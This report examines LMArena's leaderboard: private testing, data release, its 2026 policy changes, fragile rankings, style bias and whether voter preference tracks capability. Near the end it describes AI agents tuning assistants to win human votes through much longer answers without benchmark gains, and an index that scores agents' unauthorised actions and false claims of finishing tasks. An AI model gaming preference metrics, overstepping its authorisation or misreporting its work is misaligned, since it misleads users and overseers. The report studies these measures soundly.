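Singh and colleagues think providers were probably using their Arena data to gain an advantage, but they don't show that any provider trained on the prompts it collected through private testing. The clearest public example involves open data. Google reports in *Gemma 2* (2024) that it trained these open-weight models on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations. It discarded the original answers and had a larger model write most of the new ones. Google then advertised the models' Chatbot Arena scores, including 1218 for the 27-billion-parameter version, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B at 1206. The report doesn't measure how much the prompts contributed.

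The operators don't regard such training as cheating. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they said that if testing and data help models fit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, partly agrees. He distinguishes training on the test set, which uses the test questions themselves, from training on the test task, which develops the skill that the test measures. He considers training on what voters like a legitimate way to improve a model, but thinks it makes rankings unfair when some providers can do far more of it than others.

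He doubts that limiting each provider's data would solve this, because large companies would keep what they already had and could buy similar data elsewhere. He proposes releasing all the data so that every provider can train on it. This would be fairer than a cap, but it would also help every company tune its models to the site's voters. A high score would then show even more clearly that those voters like a model.

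LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but only a portion of the prompts and answers. Outsiders can use the votes to recalculate the rankings, but the votes are of little use for training without the conversations. Companies that run their own models still receive every prompt. Customers of a paid service described in LMArena's *AI Evaluations* also get samples of the feedback data, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they can use these samples to verify their results.

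## What has Arena changed, and what do its rankings show now?

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations in their audit. Arena has fully adopted only one, a public list of the models it has removed.

| Recommendation | Promise in 2025 | Rules in 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested score | Mark some early scores as provisional | Only the provider sees private results; early scores carry a "preliminary" tag | No |
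| Cap each provider's private variants | State openly that every provider may test several | Several allowed, with no set number | No |
| Remove models evenly across licence groups | Explain removals more clearly | No rule about licences | No |
| Choose the pairs that most reduce uncertainty | None | Mostly uniform sampling, with adjustments | No |
| List all removals | Mark retired models | Public list of retired models | Yes |

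LMArena made the promises in its reply to the audit. The 2026 rules are in Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, and in a slightly revised version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which was online by late October.

### Private variants and their votes

Arena still tests unreleased models anonymously and gives the results only to the provider. A test needs at least 1,000 votes, but the provider can withdraw the model sooner. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it won't stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. "The Leaderboard Illusion" called for the same rule for private variants.

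Arena still doesn't limit how many private variants each company can test. Its only numerical limit applies to all private models together. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Private variants could therefore appear in up to 80% of battles, and no rule stops one company from supplying most of them.

Votes from private testing still count towards a model's first public score. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has marked that score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". LMArena had promised to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only for providers that tested more than ten variants at once. The new rule is an improvement because it covers every model that was tested anonymously and then released, but it no longer specifies a number of votes that outsiders can check.

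Arena doesn't state whether it discards the older votes when it removes the tag. The choice matters most for models with few votes. If a provider tested 27 identical variants with 1,000 votes each, luck alone would put the best one about 22 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, about 7 of those points would remain if Arena kept the old votes, and none if it dropped them. Arena can separate votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards to votes from 1 July onward, without giving a reason.

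Arena has responded directly to the kind of mismatch between tested and released models that embarrassed Meta with Llama 4. A company can get a model onto the leaderboard before general release if it publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks of the score. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

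The written confirmation applies only to this early-release route. A company that tests a model anonymously and then launches it in the usual way doesn't have to provide it, even though the test votes can count towards the model's first score. The 30-day rule is broader, since any model launched through an API must stay accessible for that long.

### Removals and sampling

Arena now gives a newer version or a cheaper, better rival only as examples of reasons to retire a model, so it can retire models for other reasons. The public list should make formal retirements easy to follow, but it wouldn't show the silent removals that were Singh and colleagues' main concern.

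Arena now says it typically samples public models uniformly, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and user experience. In April it cited extra battles for new and leading models as an example, but it has since removed the example, so readers know less about how Arena adjusts its sampling.

In July 2025 Arena improved the weighting that corrects for uneven sampling, and it acknowledges that the new weights widened the confidence intervals. Weighting can't replace votes that a rarely shown model never received. Choosing the most informative pairs of models to compare, as Singh and colleagues recommended, would address that shortage directly.

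Arena has instead collected more votes by turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles since March 2026, and it began counting the results in May. These extra votes narrow the intervals, but they introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena now estimates and corrects for both effects.

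### Paying customers

In September 2025 Arena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Annualised sales reached $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use, so this income is less secure than subscriptions. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

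Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks. In the TechCrunch podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, Arena's founders discussed "structural neutrality" and whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic creates a conflict of interest. Arena calls itself a neutral third party. Its main stated safeguards are publishing its ranking code, some of its data and a log of changes to its methods.

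These safeguards would help outsiders spot a manipulated calculation. They are less useful for decisions Arena makes privately, such as how much private testing each company gets. Neither version of the policy mentions paying customers. There is no evidence that a payment has changed a rank, and favouring one customer would anger the others. Still, a cap on private variants would give outsiders less reason to suspect favouritism.

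### The standings in November 2026

For the week of 16–22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives these standings on Arena's main text leaderboard:

| Rank | Model | Company | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
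| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

First-placed Carbon leads third-placed Neon by 14 points, so it should win about 52% of their battles. If the margins are 95% intervals, this gap is about two standard errors, so it is only just detectable. The 7-point gap between first and second could easily be noise. Seventh place leads tenth by only 2 points, which implies a 50.3% win rate.

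By early 2026 Arena had stopped allowing ties (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*), which makes the order look more certain than it is. Under the older rule, models with overlapping intervals could share a rank, so the top four would all be first and the next six would all be third.

Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place. That same month, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). IT之家 also lists it first on two other Arena leaderboards, one for building web pages and one for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. These results are compatible because they measure different things. A text ranking can accurately record what Arena's voters like and still be a poor guide to what other users need or which model is more capable.

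### Does the score measure voters' preferences accurately?

With scores this close, very few votes can decide the order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Because trying every combination would have taken far too long, they estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In an older Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two votes swapped the two versions of GPT-4 in first and second place.

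In the two deleted votes, the second-placed model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry score, because each vote moves the score in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. A loss when the model had a 95% chance of winning lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss in an even match.

This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues picked the votes that mattered most. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the winner. Other close rankings are fragile too. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change first place. These results are a good reason to ignore tiny gaps, but they don't mean that two voters could overturn a large lead. Deliberate vote manipulation is a separate risk, and since September 2025 Arena has filtered out users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual.

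Hays and colleagues study a problem that would remain even if Arena banned private testing. A company can publicly release several nearly identical models, and chance affects each one's score separately. To measure the effect, they treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. They added one to five copies of each model in turn and recorded the best rank any copy reached.

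Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy because the scores were so close together. The top model led the 20th by about 56 points, or roughly three points per place, and would win only 58% of battles against it. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair, such as coding.

Companies can get similar chances on the real leaderboard. In November, Anthropic had six models in the top ten, all within 5 points of each other. They are different models released over many months, so this doesn't suggest manipulation. But six nearly equal models still give a company more chances of a high rank than one model would.

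Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each company ranks its own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A above B. If A scores 1495 and B scores 1510, both count as 1495. The company can't benefit from a lucky score for B, so on average its best score is no higher than if it had entered A alone.

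The method relies on a company's ranking of its own models, but the company may not know which is best or may have a reason to misreport the order. It might rank its open-weight model above a stronger closed one so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't count against the open one. One version of the method therefore ignores the company's ranking once the models' confidence intervals no longer overlap. Arena's policy doesn't ask companies for a ranking.

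### Do Arena's voters and prompts represent other uses?

When Arena introduced its Expert leaderboard in November 2025, only 5.5% of Arena's prompts qualified, so the overall score depends mostly on easier questions. Arena also added separate leaderboards for fields such as law, medicine and mathematics, which should be more useful to people in those fields. The prompts behind the overall score also keep changing. The battles Arena added in May 2026 contain more long queries, difficult questions and coding, so a model's score may shift even if the model stays the same.

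Votes from a different group of people can partly check Arena's rankings. Compar:IA, a French government website, also asks users to choose between anonymous answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared the two sites' rankings of 49 models and found a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. The two groups of voters broadly agree on which models are better, but individual models can still rank quite differently on the two sites.

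Most conversations on both sites are also short. In about 89% of the French battles, users asked only one question before voting. Someone who works with a model for hours may care more about errors that appear later.

### Does preference track capability?

An Arena score doesn't show whether a model's answers are good enough, because the calculation treats a "both are bad" vote as a tie. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters also came to expect more, and the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%.

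Style makes it harder to judge how closely Arena's rankings are linked to capability. Arena has corrected for answer length and formatting by default since May 2025. To test the effect of such corrections, Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 French votes that picked a winner, covering 116 models. They measured formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure in the text each voter had seen.

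A typical difference in the use of bold text (one standard deviation) was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which means winning 52.6% of otherwise even matches. More varied vocabulary had a slightly stronger association, at 17%. Such small advantages can matter when many models are ranked close together. Correcting for all the measured features moved 36 models by at least ten places, with GPT-5.3 gaining 43 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b losing 48.

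The corrected rankings didn't match capability any better, though. For 38 models that also had scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the index's correlation with the ranking was 0.72 before any correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. The difference between the first two is well within the uncertainty. Good models may write clearer answers, in which case the correction removes some real quality along with the effect of style. To settle this, researchers would need to show voters the same content in different styles.

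*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to directly comparing human preference with capability. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same 30-billion-parameter base model. The researchers then tested the assistants on benchmarks and had people vote on them in blind battles. Benchmark and voting results had a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was strongest for WildBench, a chat test with an AI judge, and absent for competition mathematics. The assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, came eighth of ten in the human vote. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner.

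The agents then received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten assistants did better with voters, relative to NVIDIA's own version of the model, even after a correction for style. But benchmark scores hardly changed, and the gains in votes were unrelated to the changes in benchmark scores (correlation −0.19). The assistant that gained the most with voters now gave a typical answer of 508 tokens (words or parts of words), up from 61.

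Unlike the audit's own training experiment, this one used human votes. It suggests that a company can use such votes to make its model please people more without improving its scores on standard tests. But ten small models are too few to measure the relationship precisely. In the most extreme case, the first answers were also very short, so the longer ones may really have been more useful.

Arena now uses other measures as well as votes. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to correct it. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures also need checking. In September Arena rewrote its "steerability" score because the old version rewarded agents for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, but not for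 getting the task right the first time.
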